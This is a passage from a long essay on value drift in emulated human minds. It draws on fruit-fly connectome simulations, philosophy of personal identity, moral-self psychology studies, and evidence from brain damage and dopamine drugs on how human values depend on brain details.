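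How much harm an edit does also depends on what it changes. Some people can still think and speak after losing large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery, but subtle chemical changes can alter a personality. Antidepressants affect emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style. Moment-to-moment signalling seems to be robust, while the processes behind mood and long-term learning are delicate. People would probably most like to improve the delicate processes, where damage is slowest to show. An edit could also change what the mind cares about, which a test of ability would not detect.

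An experimenter could recover from a failed change by restoring a saved state, but each failed copy would still be a damaged person. Anyone who ran the search on copies of themselves would have to accept creating hundreds of psychologically broken ones in every round. That would deter most people, and those it did not deter may be less cautious than average.

The brain's parts are also tuned to one another, so improving one can disrupt the rest. Williams syndrome may show how this could happen. People with the syndrome lack a stretch of chromosome 7 and have difficulty with most kinds of thinking, and many can't learn basic arithmetic. Yet they often speak early and with large vocabularies, and as children they are extremely sociable and lack the usual fear of strangers. The rear of their cortex is unusually small, while the frontal lobes are close to normal. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon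 suggests that signals from the frontal lobes, including some social emotions, dominate because competing signals are weak. Practice may also explain some of the verbal skill. If Deacon is right, enlarging the frontal lobes of an emulated mind could produce a similar imbalance.

The best reply is that brains adjust. Other regions can often compensate for a damaged one, and brains rewire themselves with use. An editor could make one small change, give the mind a few years to adjust, and then make another. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the speed that premise 3 relies on. It may also stop working, because a mind that has already adjusted to several changes may have little capacity left to adjust to another.

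Testing combinations of edits in advance quickly becomes expensive. A hundred individually harmless edits make 4,950 pairs, and at $28.8 million for each monthly test, trying every pair once would cost about $143 billion. The same edits make 161,700 groups of three.

### Edits to simulated flies

Nobody can yet perform these experiments on an emulated person, but neuroscientists have made similar edits to the fruit fly models. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) investigated which neurons a fly needs to start feeding. They switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in their whole-brain model, silenced each of the 200 most responsive neurons in turn, and measured the effect on a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. In the model, 47 neurons responded to sugar and could drive the motor neuron.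 Silencing any one of 14 of these reduced the motor neuron's firing by at least a fifth.

The team then checked the model against living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. The figure falls to 84 per cent without the 106 types, most of which have no effect on the proboscis and so are easy to predict. The wiring mattered, because when the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the sugar signal activated the motor neuron in only 1 run out of 100.

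Opacity is therefore not much of an obstacle for a simple reflex. The model does worse on the kinds of signalling that a mood-altering edit would have to change. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the model also treats neurons releasing dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as simply excitatory. An edit that imitated an antidepressant would therefore mean very little in this model.

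*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) tested larger edits. The team simulated 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the published settings of the Shiu model, and connected the network to a virtual body. Two fixed, hand-written rules translated odours and approaching objects into sensory signals, and motor signals into walking. With its original wiring, the simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources in nine arenas. When the team shuffled which neurons connected to which, but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections, the fly reached 18 per cent.

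They also removed neurons, in an arena where the intact fly always reached all three sources. With 20 per cent of its neurons removed at random, the fly reached an average of 2.5 sources. This fell to 1.3 with 30 per cent removed and 0.3 with half removed. But removing the 1 per cent of neurons with the most synapses left it unable to reach any, largely because it could barely walk. How well this brain tolerates damage therefore depends on which neurons an editor removes. An editor choosing neurons at random would usually hit unimportant ones, so most of its edits would be survivable but useless.

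The same study contains something close to a module swap. The mushroom body is the part of an insect's brain that learns about smells. Without it, the simulated fly walked normally and avoided walls but reached none of the three odour sources. The team then replaced the mushroom body's output with a constant, roughly the intact fly's usual level of attraction to odours, and the fly reached all three sources in every run. Swapping a module looks easy when the rest of the system uses only one number from it. Here that was true because of the team's own steering rule, and few connections between parts of a human brain are likely to be so simple. The replacement is also defective, because a fly with a fixed attraction to odours can never learn to avoid one.

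### Why brains that cannot learn settle so little

In the original Shiu model, every connection strength is fixed. Editing the model can change what the simulated fly does over the next few seconds, but the fly cannot get used to the edit, compensate for it or gradually malfunction because of it. The dispute about fragility is mostly about those slower effects.

In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (November 2026), Asis allowed one type of connection in the model to change, the 18,674 connections from the Kenyon cells to the output neurons that promote approach or avoidance. When an odour was paired with an artificial punishment signal, the active connections to the approach neurons weakened. After 30 pairings, the approach neurons' response to the punished odour had fallen from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while responses to other odours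 had changed little. The model then learned to avoid a second odour 85.5 per cent as well as an untrained brain did, and kept 88 per cent of what it had learned about the first.

Asis also compared two learning rules on the same wiring. The first rule weakens a connection after punishment and otherwise lets it drift back. The second also strengthens a connection if the punishment arrives before the odour. With the first rule, a simulated fly got stuck after one cycle of learning and unlearning, so a test that stopped there would have missed the failure. With the second, it completed all four cycles.

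These results depend heavily on settings that Asis chose. Asis had to multiply the strength of one set of connections by eight before enough Kenyon cells would respond to an odour. With a factor of six, the model learned the second odour only about a quarter as strongly. Asis also left out connections made of fewer than five synapses. In a single run that included them, training on the second odour no longer made the memory of the first fade faster than it did over an equal period without training. The wiring map doesn't show which version is closer to a real fly.

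Minnick and colleagues also let their fly learn, by weakening the same type of connection during punishment, and found a problem that is harder to notice. All 20 simulated flies walked to the odour before training, and none did afterwards. But flies punished with no odour present avoided the odour just as thoroughly. About two-thirds of their Kenyon cells fired all the time, so the model did not distinguish a punished smell from no smell.

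In a living fly, only 5 to 10 per cent of these cells respond to an odour. Knowing this, the team reduced the output of one class of neuron to 15 per cent of its original strength. After that, punishment alone had no effect, and only pairing it with the odour produced avoidance. Asis had corrected a similar fault by reversing the effect of 44 excitatory neurons. Both repairs came from knowledge of real flies. A blind search that scored its copies on whether they avoided the odour after being punished in its presence would have scored the faulty and repaired brains the same.

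## What continuity of human values means and why people want it

Researchers used what they knew about living flies to repair the simulated ones, but nobody has a reference like that for values. People revise their convictions throughout their lives and are often glad they did, so someone editing an emulated mind can't treat every departure from the original as a fault. According to Premise 5, fast change would break continuity of values. Whether that is true, and whether anyone should mind, depends on what kind of connection would break.

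### Survival of the person and survival of the values

People who consider emulation usually ask first whether they would survive it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a machine that scans a man named Dave and starts an emulation of him without harming his brain. There would be two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave should keep the house and the friends, because he is Dave. But if DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain would make him Dave. By this argument, slicing up a person's brain to emulate it would kill that person.

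Chalmers thinks the best reply is that Dave's life has branched, much as it would if surgeons put the two halves of his brain into different bodies, and that he survives as both men. He leans towards optimism but would still hesitate before a destructive scan. He also cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers about a machine that destroys a body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter. Of those who answered, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent the view that the person dies.

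Dave's values survive whether or not DigiDave is Dave, because a faithful DigiDave starts with all of Dave's convictions. That may be little comfort to Dave if he cares mostly about his own future. But if he cares mostly about protecting a particular forest, DigiDave will start out just as devoted to protecting it.

A person can also survive the loss of their values. Someone who undergoes a religious conversion at 40 is still responsible for debts they took on before it, and some brain diseases destroy a patient's concern for other people but leave the patient alive with most of their memories.

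Chalmers's best-known argument about survival shows how much the two can differ. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month with a circuit that does exactly the same job, and call the man after *n* months Dave*ₙ*. Replacing 1 per cent of a brain surely doesn't turn him into someone else, so each Dave*ₙ*₊₁ is the same person as Dave*ₙ*. If *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*, so Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is still Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to say that one of the replacements kills him, or that he dies gradually. The first option becomes less plausible as the replaced parts get smaller, since eventually replacing a single neuron would have to be fatal. The second suggests that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains may be slowly killing all of us.

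Chalmers extends the argument to redesign. He thinks the original person would also survive if engineers overhauled their mind one component at a time, as long as each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before.

In the gradual upload, every new part does what the old part did, so Dave₁₀₀ cares about whatever Dave cared about. But the overhaul's new parts do different things, so Dave could survive all the changes by Chalmers's standard and still lose all his original concerns.

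One objection to talking about an emulated mind's values at all is that if software can't be conscious, nobody is there to care about anything. Chalmers answers with the same monthly replacements. Suppose Dave's experience faded as the circuits went in, so that at some point he saw only in black and white. The circuits do exactly what his neurons did, so he would go on describing colours and notice nothing wrong. He would be reasoning normally but badly mistaken about his own experience. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, and he finds it hard to believe that experience would vanish all at once, so he concludes that it would remain throughout. The argument assumes that circuits can duplicate everything a neuron contributes, and it makes the conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it.

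### Four senses of continuity

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Two stages of a life are connected to the extent that direct links hold between them, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still holding a belief or value. Parfit counts connectedness as strong when there are at least half as many direct links as hold over a single day in nearly anyone's life. Continuity requires only overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may have few direct links with herself at eight, but she is continuous with that child because each day of her life was strongly connected to the day before. Continuity, unlike connectedness, is transitive, and Parfit thought connectedness mattered more for survival, according to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare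 (2019).

Applied to values alone, the distinction gives two senses of continuity. Two more have to do with approval and with groups:

- *Same content:* the later mind cares about the same things as the earlier one, about as strongly.
- *Unbroken chain:* the values at each stage are close to those at the stage before, however far they end up from where they began.
- *Endorsement:* the earlier mind would approve of the change if it understood it.
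- *Unchanged mix:* across a whole population, each value has about the same share of adherents as before.

People want each kind of continuity for different reasons. Someone devoted to a cause has a reason to want the content of human values to stay the same, because they want the cause to have supporters in the future. It may not matter to them whether they are among those supporters.

Parfit (1982) points out that without an unbroken chain, linked by memory and intention, we could not act, plan or even think. But in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he argues that as the connections within a life weaken, we have less reason to hold someone to past commitments, because we may come to regard the later self as distinct from the self that made them. This would be a problem for Shulman's lineages that agree not to copy themselves, because after enough edits a member could reasonably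 say that someone else had agreed.

A person who would endorse a change in their values has some authority over what they become, even if very little stays the same. Keeping the mix of values in a population unchanged matters most where the number of people who hold each value decides the outcome, as in an election.

Value drift, as used here, is a change in values that the earlier mind did not choose or would not have approved. Because this definition depends mainly on that mind's approval, drift can include changes for the better. A bigot who gradually loses his prejudices by living among the people he despised has undergone value drift if his earlier self would have been disgusted by the result.

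### Testing the senses on four cases

An exact copy is the easy case. It starts with the same values as the original, so the original has nothing to disapprove of. The mix of values in the population changes slightly, because one more person holds that set. The two then have different experiences, and their values may diverge, as those of identical twins do.

Now suppose a mind goes through 1,000 edits, and each version keeps 99.9 per cent of the previous version's values. If the losses compound, the share of the original values that remains is

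0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The chain of versions never breaks, because each differs from its predecessor by no more than a tenth of a per cent. But the share of the first version's values that remain drops below half at the 693rd edit, and the last version has only about 37 per cent of them. At one edit a month, all 1,000 edits would take about 83 years at human speed, or less than 17 years at five times human speed.

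The 37 per cent figure depends on each edit replacing values at random, including ones that earlier edits have already replaced. If every edit replaced a different 0.1 per cent of the original values, none would remain at the end. If all the edits fell within the same 10 per cent of values, at least 90 per cent would be untouched. Counting also gives every value equal weight, though losing an unwillingness to kill would matter more than losing fifty tastes in music. Still, a tester who compared each version only with the one before would measure 99.9 per cent every time and see no reason to stop.

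Endorsement, like connectedness, can fail along such a chain even if every version freely chooses the next edit. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala imagines someone who dislikes the idea of permanent bliss but, on a bad day, adjusts their brain to feel a little better all the time. Permanent bliss then looks less repellent, so they adjust a little further. Each version approves of the next, but the first would have been horrified by the last. It therefore matters a great deal whether the original mind would endorse the final version, or only the version just before it would.

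The third case is an edit that makes the mind approve of it. For example, an employer might alter an emulated mind so that it loves work and never wants a holiday. Afterwards, the mind is grateful and would refuse to be changed back. Its gratitude isn't evidence that the change was good for it, because the employer could have written the same gratitude into almost any edit. The mind as it was before the edit is the one that should judge the change.

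But the earlier mind may reject a change out of ignorance, like a teenager who is certain of never wanting children. A fairer test is to give the earlier mind the facts and arguments first, without altering what it cares about, and then ask whether it accepts the change. This is sometimes impossible, because a person may have to become a parent to understand what parents feel. Even then, people can approve of a way of changing without knowing where it will lead. Many people are happy for experience and good arguments to change their minds but would object if an employer changed them with a software update.

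In the last case, the population's mix of values changes although no individual's values do. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 emulated minds are workaholics, and each of them makes 999 copies of itself while the others make none. Workaholics then make up 10,000 of the 10,990 minds, or 91 per cent, up from 1 per cent. Checking each mind for changed values would not reveal this shift. A population's mix can also stay the same while individuals change, if as many people give up a value as adopt it.

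| Case | Same content | Unbroken chain | Endorsement by the earlier mind | Unchanged mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes, at the start | Yes | Nothing to object to | Nearly, for a single copy |
| 1,000 small edits | About 37 per cent | Yes | Possible at each step, doubtful overall | Depends on how many minds make the edits |
| Edit that produces its own approval | No | Only if the edit is small | No | Nearly, if one mind changes |
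| Some minds multiply | Yes, in each individual | Yes, in each individual | No individual has changed | No |

Premise 5 is therefore too simple. Fast change can leave an unbroken chain if each step is small, and the original mind can fully approve of it. Fast change can also transform a population without changing any individual in it.

### Moral change and seeing someone as a different person

A person's values might also matter to other people, and psychologists have some evidence on how much. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online studies with American participants. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who receives replacement brain tissue after a car crash. In one version he thinks and acts as before. In the others he has lost one thing: the ability to recognise objects, all his desires, his memories, or his moral conscience. Participants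 rated how much they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

The average was 2.3 for the unchanged Jim, 2.7 for the Jim who couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 for both the Jim without desires and the Jim without memories, and 4.8 for the Jim without a conscience. Losing his conscience clearly had the largest effect, but 4 was the neutral point, so the group leaned only slightly towards thinking that Jim was gone.

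The second study asked 209 people to imagine pills that each remove a single trait, and to rate how much each pill would change a person, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 60.7, other personality traits 51.8, desires 40.4, memories 39.2 and perception 37.7. Some of the moral pills removed bad traits, and these also scored high, with 73.6 for curing psychopathy and 64.0 for stopping someone being a jerk, so a great moral improvement also makes a person seem different. Ratings for memory loss varied widely. Losing memories of time with one's parents scored 53.4, but losing memories of commuting to work scored 21.7, less than losing the ability to see colours.

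In one study, 318 people imagined a soul moving into a new body. They thought moral traits were the most likely to move with it and fingerprints the least likely. In another, 118 people chose which trait in a pair would survive reincarnation. They chose honesty in 89 per cent of the trials that included it. The least popular moral trait, wholesomeness, was chosen in 58.5 per cent of its trials, compared with 46.6 per cent for creativity, the most popular non-moral trait. Believing in souls or reincarnation made no difference.

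In the fifth study, which is closer to ordinary life, 79 people pictured meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how far various changes would alter the friend's true self. On average, they rated moral changes at 62.3 per cent, memory changes at 36.1 and changes in preferences, such as a new liking for classical music, at 31.1. People evidently give more weight to moral convictions than to preferences. If 1,000 edits left 37 per cent of a mind's values, its friends would probably care a great deal about which values remained.

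In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), the same researchers studied real changes by surveying 248 people, mostly spouses, close to someone with one of three diseases. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they sensed that the patient was "still the same person underneath". The averages were 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases impaired daily life about equally.

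The researchers then fitted a statistical model to find which symptoms were associated with a sense that the patient had become someone else. With the other symptoms held constant, a patient one standard deviation higher on moral change was about 0.73 standard deviations higher on perceived change of identity. The corresponding figure for language difficulty was only 0.15, and memory loss had no detectable effect. Moral change was also associated with damaged relationships, and perceived change of identity accounted for that link.

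The finding about memory is less certain than the finding about morality. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, memory loss had a coefficient of 0.28 that narrowly missed statistical significance, and a larger sample might have confirmed the effect. The participants were volunteers from online support groups, and each rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity. Someone who feels that her husband has become a stranger may remember him as kinder than he was before the illness.

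Feldman and Wong (2025) replicated the main result of the 2014 work in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*. *Investigating the Moral Self* describes a related result, that moral change in either direction disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does. It also describes this difference as smaller, and sometimes absent, among people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits.

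These studies can't show whether a person literally survives moral change. When people say that Jim is no longer Jim, they may only mean that he is very unlike his old self. *The moral self and moral duties* argues that similarity does not fully explain these answers, but concedes that its design could not fully separate similarity from identity. Most of the evidence also concerns how people see others, and memory loss may feel worse to the person it happens to than it looks to a friend.

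The standard people use may itself change. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found in *Value Judgments and the True Self* that people see moral improvement as closer to someone's true self than moral decline. Lee and Feldman repeated the work in 2025 and found the same effect at about half the size on the main measure. Whether a change looks like improvement depends on the observer's own morals. If the values of a whole society of emulated minds changed in the same way, its members would approve of one another's changes and might feel that everyone was becoming more truly themselves, while a biological relative whose values had not changed could see them as strangers.

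### Whether a break would be a loss

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people. He defines a posthuman as someone with a healthy lifespan, a capacity for thought or a capacity for emotion far beyond what anyone can now reach without new technology. He discusses a theory on which something is valuable for a person if that person would value it when perfectly rational, perfectly informed and perfectly acquainted with it. By that standard, we may already have reason to hold values that we can't yet appreciate. A young child can't see why adults value romantic love so much, and adults may likewise be unable to see the value of emotions that human brains can't produce.

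Bostrom also thinks people could change this much and remain themselves. He suggests the case is strongest if the change is gradual, the person freely chooses each step, and the new abilities leave the old ones intact and usable. The person should also keep their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships, and the change should fit into their life story. He doesn't insist on every condition, because nobody does for emigration or religious conversion. Growing up transforms a baby more than most of the changes people worry about, and we would think it a misfortune if a child failed to grow up.

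But becoming acquainted with a new way of life may itself change a person's values. Bostrom notes that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than become paraplegic, while most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He infers that people who live in a condition are usually the better judges of it. This seems right for paraplegia, because someone can discover that friendship and work are still available and still matter. But an edited mind may have new standards as well as new information, and then its satisfaction is no better evidence of a good life than the gratitude of the mind that loves work. Rubin (2009) makes a related objection to transhumanists, who favour this kind of enhancement, arguing that it may change the meaning of familiar aims in ways we can't now understand, so a posthuman who still speaks of love or knowledge may not mean what we mean.

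The comparison with growing up has a similar weakness. Billions of people have been both children and adults, and adults who remember childhood raise the next generation, but nobody has been posthuman. Bostrom also claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and he deliberately sets aside risks and effects on society. His claim gives no reason to expect that a blind search for productive workers would find those lives, or that they would survive the kind of competition the roboticist Hans Moravec forecasts.

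The philosopher Nicholas Agar reaches the opposite conclusion in *Humanity's End* (2010). He accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far above their present limits. In his view, an experience can be valuable for members of one species but not another, and human ways of living and loving matter to us as humans. A radically enhanced person would probably lose interest in them, and whatever replaced them might be excellent for the new being without making up for what the person had given up.

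Bostrom's description of early enhancement shows how a break in continuity might begin. The enhanced person stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends and finds new friends who can discuss more important things. Bostrom presents this as an improvement, and it may well be one for that person, but the old friends could reasonably disagree.

Bostrom considers an objection much like Agar's, that turning a human into a posthuman would benefit the human no more than turning a clover into a rhododendron would benefit the clover. He thinks this objection appeals to people partly because they worry that the clover would cease to exist, a worry he has already answered for humans. One could add that children also lose interest in things they love, and we don't conclude that they should stay children. Agar can reply that growing up is part of a human life and radical enhancement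 is not. But then he has to explain why the species' present limits deserve so much respect, since evolution set them by what helped our ancestors reproduce.

I think Agar's position rests more on attachment than on any ranking of lives. Parents can refuse to exchange their child for a better one without believing that theirs is the best possible child.

That kind of loyalty gives people a reason to resist losing human values even if the replacements would be just as good. It gives them much less reason to object to an unedited copy, which has the same abilities and attachments as the original.

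Other people see nothing new in the problem, because each generation's values already differ from the last one's. A commenter on Sotala's essay asked why we should privilege the present. Most people now reject much of what their great-great-grandparents believed about slavery, women and punishment, and few want to go back. If it would have been wrong for the Victorians to fix everyone's values permanently, it is hard to see why we would be entitled to.

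This is a good argument against demanding that values keep the same content forever, but it works less well against demanding endorsement. We approve of past moral changes by standards that those changes helped to create, so our approval can't settle whether they were improvements. Some of these changes have better support than our approval. Many abolitionists appealed to Christian beliefs that slaveholders shared, so a slaveholder could have come to reject slavery for reasons he already accepted. Editing an emulated mind's sense of guilt could change its values without giving it any reason to change them.

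Past changes in values also took place in much the same kind of brain. Sotala lists traits that appear in cultures across the world, including jokes, mourning, music, hospitality and telling right from wrong. A Victorian and a modern teenager disagree about a great deal, but both have all of these traits. Editing emulated brains could remove some of them, and then the record of earlier generations would be a poor guide to what followed.

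The pace would be different too. Parents and children usually have decades to argue, and each has some influence on the other. Emulated minds running at five times human speed would live through 150 years while a biological person aged from 40 to 70.

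## How closely human values depend on the brain's details

Even a small error in an emulation would have time to matter over 150 years of running. If human values depend on the evolved brain (Premise 4), an emulated mind's values could drift before anybody edited it, because the emulation itself would be slightly wrong. How far they drifted would depend on which brain details those values rely on and whether errors in those details stayed small.

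### Firing and learning

A model of a neuron needs rules for firing and rules for learning. The firing rules describe how the cell responds, over milliseconds, to the signals it receives. Physiologists have tested equations for this for decades, and the equations work well. The learning rules describe how activity changes the cell and its connections. Some connections strengthen or weaken for only a second or so, others for hours. Over days and weeks, connections grow and disappear. The slower changes involve more of the cell's machinery, including the machinery that switches on genes and builds proteins, and scientists understand these changes less well.

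The missing data are hard to collect. To see how a connection changes over several hours, a researcher would have to look at it repeatedly, but the sharpest microscopes work only on dead tissue, so they capture a single moment. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a known way, preserve them at different times and compare the results. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a brain.

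A bad error in the firing rules would probably show up at once, as a seizure or garbled speech. An error in the learning rules could stay hidden, because the scan supplies connection strengths that are correct on the first day. Suppose that a man's devotion to his brother has a strength of 100. Time with his brother adds 10 a year, and forgetting removes 10 per cent a year, so it stays at 100. His emulation also starts at 100, but its model of forgetting removes 12 per cent a year. Its devotion will eventually settle at

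10 / 0.12 ≈ 83

After a month it has fallen by only about 0.2, which no test would detect. After ten years it is down to 88.

A real attachment cannot be reduced to a single number, and emulation errors would differ between cell types, so some concerns would weaken while others grew. The emulated mind could remain fully coherent. To old friends, it might seem like someone who had spent years on a drug, still recognisable but with different moods and reactions, and the mind itself might attribute the change to age.

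People probably differ mostly in how their brains are wired rather than in their learning rules, so one set of rules could work for everyone. That would save a great deal of work, but it would also give every emulated mind the same errors. If they all drifted in the same direction, researchers could detect the drift only by comparing them with biological people, not with one another.

Zanichelli and colleagues' scales for describing emulations include the time over which a model learns, from seconds through days to years, and its personality, from no traits to a complete profile. But they treat whether an emulation preserves someone's personality as outside the scope of their report.

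### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Modellers who don't know the learning rules could leave parts of the model adjustable and use machine learning to train it until the whole model performs well. But many different mechanisms can perform equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that even recordings of brain activity often fail to determine a model's parameters, so they want more experiments that switch particular cells on and off.

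Training for performance favours any learning method that works, whether or not the human brain uses it. The resulting emulation might behave like the original person for 30 seconds, while the copied wiring still largely controlled it. Over the following months, the trained parts would change that wiring through their own method of learning, and the mind would gradually become less human. Nobody has built such a model, so the 30 seconds is only an illustration. In the worm-fly hybrid, however, trained parts have already produced lifelike behaviour with the wrong animal's brain attached.

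The more the modellers leave to training, the more serious this danger is. Shiu's fly model has one fitted constant for the whole brain, which leaves much less room for an alien way of learning than thousands of trainable parts in every cell would. Modellers could reduce the danger by training each part to match recordings of real cells instead of rewarding overall performance. However, in every species that Zanichelli and colleagues examined, the recordings are at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's life, so they provide little information about changes that take years.

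The same temptation would return even after someone had built a faithful emulation, because running it on 20,000 chips is expensive and a smaller network trained to imitate it would be much cheaper. Imitating a person's next few seconds of behaviour might not take much training data, but the trainers might have to run the full emulation for a decade before they could train a network to imitate how that person's convictions develop over that time.

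### Brain damage and moral judgement

Nobody can yet observe whether an emulated mind's values drift, but doctors can observe people whose brains have changed. Much of the research concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues compared six people who had suffered vmPFC damage on both sides as adults with 12 patients who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. All six vmPFC patients had much less empathy, guilt and embarrassment than normal, but their general intelligence and knowledge of moral rules were largely intact.

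The participants judged 50 imaginary situations, 21 of which involved a personal and emotionally repellent action, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five others. The odds of a vmPFC patient approving such an action were 2.8 times those of a healthy participant and 3.3 times those of a patient with other brain damage. The whole difference came from 13 hard cases, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. In the eight easy ones, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of raising it, every vmPFC patient said no. The vmPFC patients also gave normal answers when the harm was less direct, such as diverting the boxcar towards one person.

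Six patients is a small sample, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine other studies that found the same tendency in people with vmPFC damage, frontal brain injuries or frontotemporal dementia. The meaning of this tendency is less clear. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, notes that someone who would push the man off the bridge may care more about saving lives, care less about the rule against harm, or be more inclined to act. The usual dilemmas can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. The review describes a method that does so by using versions in which the action does more harm than good and versions in which a moral rule requires the action.

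Damage to the hippocampus can shift moral judgement the other way. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested people with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain, which severely impairs memory. These patients were less willing than healthy people to harm one person for the sake of several, and their skin showed stronger signs of emotional arousal.

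Responding to an imaginary dilemma is very different from acting. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, asked people to make a real physical effort. Participants could rest for one credit, or squeeze a handle at 30 to 70 per cent of their full strength for two to ten credits, which the researchers later converted into money. In half the trials, the credits went to a stranger. The 25 patients with vmPFC damage earned about as much for themselves as the other participants did, but they earned 27 per cent less for the stranger than the 40 healthy participants did, and 24 per cent less than the 15 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

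This is stronger evidence of a change in values than the dilemmas provide, because the patients were still willing to work but had become less willing to do it for someone else. The location of the damage also mattered, with damage near the midline associated with less help for the stranger and damage further to the side with relatively more. An emulation that was slightly wrong in this region might therefore make a person more selfish or more generous.

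One recent result points the other way. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) showed participants pictures of child refugees. Before each picture, participants chose whether to concentrate on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The researchers expected patients with vmPFC damage to avoid the feelings, but the 13 patients chose them 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people with other damage and 37 per cent for healthy people. Perhaps the damage reduces what people will give up for others but not their willingness to think about them, since choosing to think about feelings takes much less effort than squeezing a handle. The groups were small, though, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

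### Drugs that change what people want

A wrong learning rule would affect cells throughout an emulated brain, so a drug is a closer comparison than an injury. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward. Many patients take dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors, and some then develop impulse-control disorders such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour.

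Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. MDedge reported that 17 per cent of those on dopamine agonists currently had an impulse control disorder, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Compulsive buying was the most common, affecting 7.2 per cent of patients on agonists and 2.9 per cent of the rest. A drug manufacturer supported the study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, though the company probably would not have wanted this result. Binck, Pauly and colleagues found similar rates, 15.4 and 6.9 per cent, in a later group of 470 patients (*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, 2020).

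Following patients over time gives higher figures, because it catches disorders that come and go. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, saw 411 patients every year for up to five years. They estimated that, among patients who started without a disorder, 51.5 per cent of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop one within five years, compared with 12.4 per cent of those who never had. The second figure is imprecise because few patients had never taken an agonist. Higher doses and longer treatment each raised the risk.

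Levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, had no such strong association. Two treatments for the same dopamine shortage can therefore affect what a person wants quite differently. A model could match the brain's overall dopamine level and still be wrong about how the dopamine acts.

It is debatable whether these patients' values change. A man who gambles away his savings may still love his family and hate what he is doing, in which case the drug has changed his urges but not his convictions. The disorders also fade gradually when patients stop taking agonists, which suggests that their earlier priorities remained. An emulated mind with the same fault would have no drug to stop taking, so someone would have to notice the change and trace it to one of the model's settings. The longer this took, the more time new habits would have to form.

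### What survives

In both Koenigs and colleagues' study and Lockwood and colleagues', people with damage outside the vmPFC made much the same moral choices as people with no brain damage. Many of these comparison patients had suffered bleeding in the brain, so their injuries were not minor. The location of damage seems to affect values more than the amount does.

Dementia shows the same contrast over a longer period. Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 studies in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*. People with Alzheimer's disease usually kept their emotional aversion to harming others even as their memory and reasoning declined, while people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia often lost it. The frontotemporal group also tended to judge attempted harm too leniently and accidental harm too harshly, as though they no longer considered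 intentions. According to *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, such patients approve of harm more often even in easy cases, where all of Koenigs's patients had rejected it.

Patients' conduct changes as well. Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, combined 14 studies covering 236,360 people. On average, 52.8 per cent of patients with behavioural frontotemporal dementia had shown what they call criminal risk behaviour, compared with 12.3 per cent of those with Alzheimer's. The gap is very large, although the category ranges from homicide to urinating in public and only 339 of the patients had the behavioural form.

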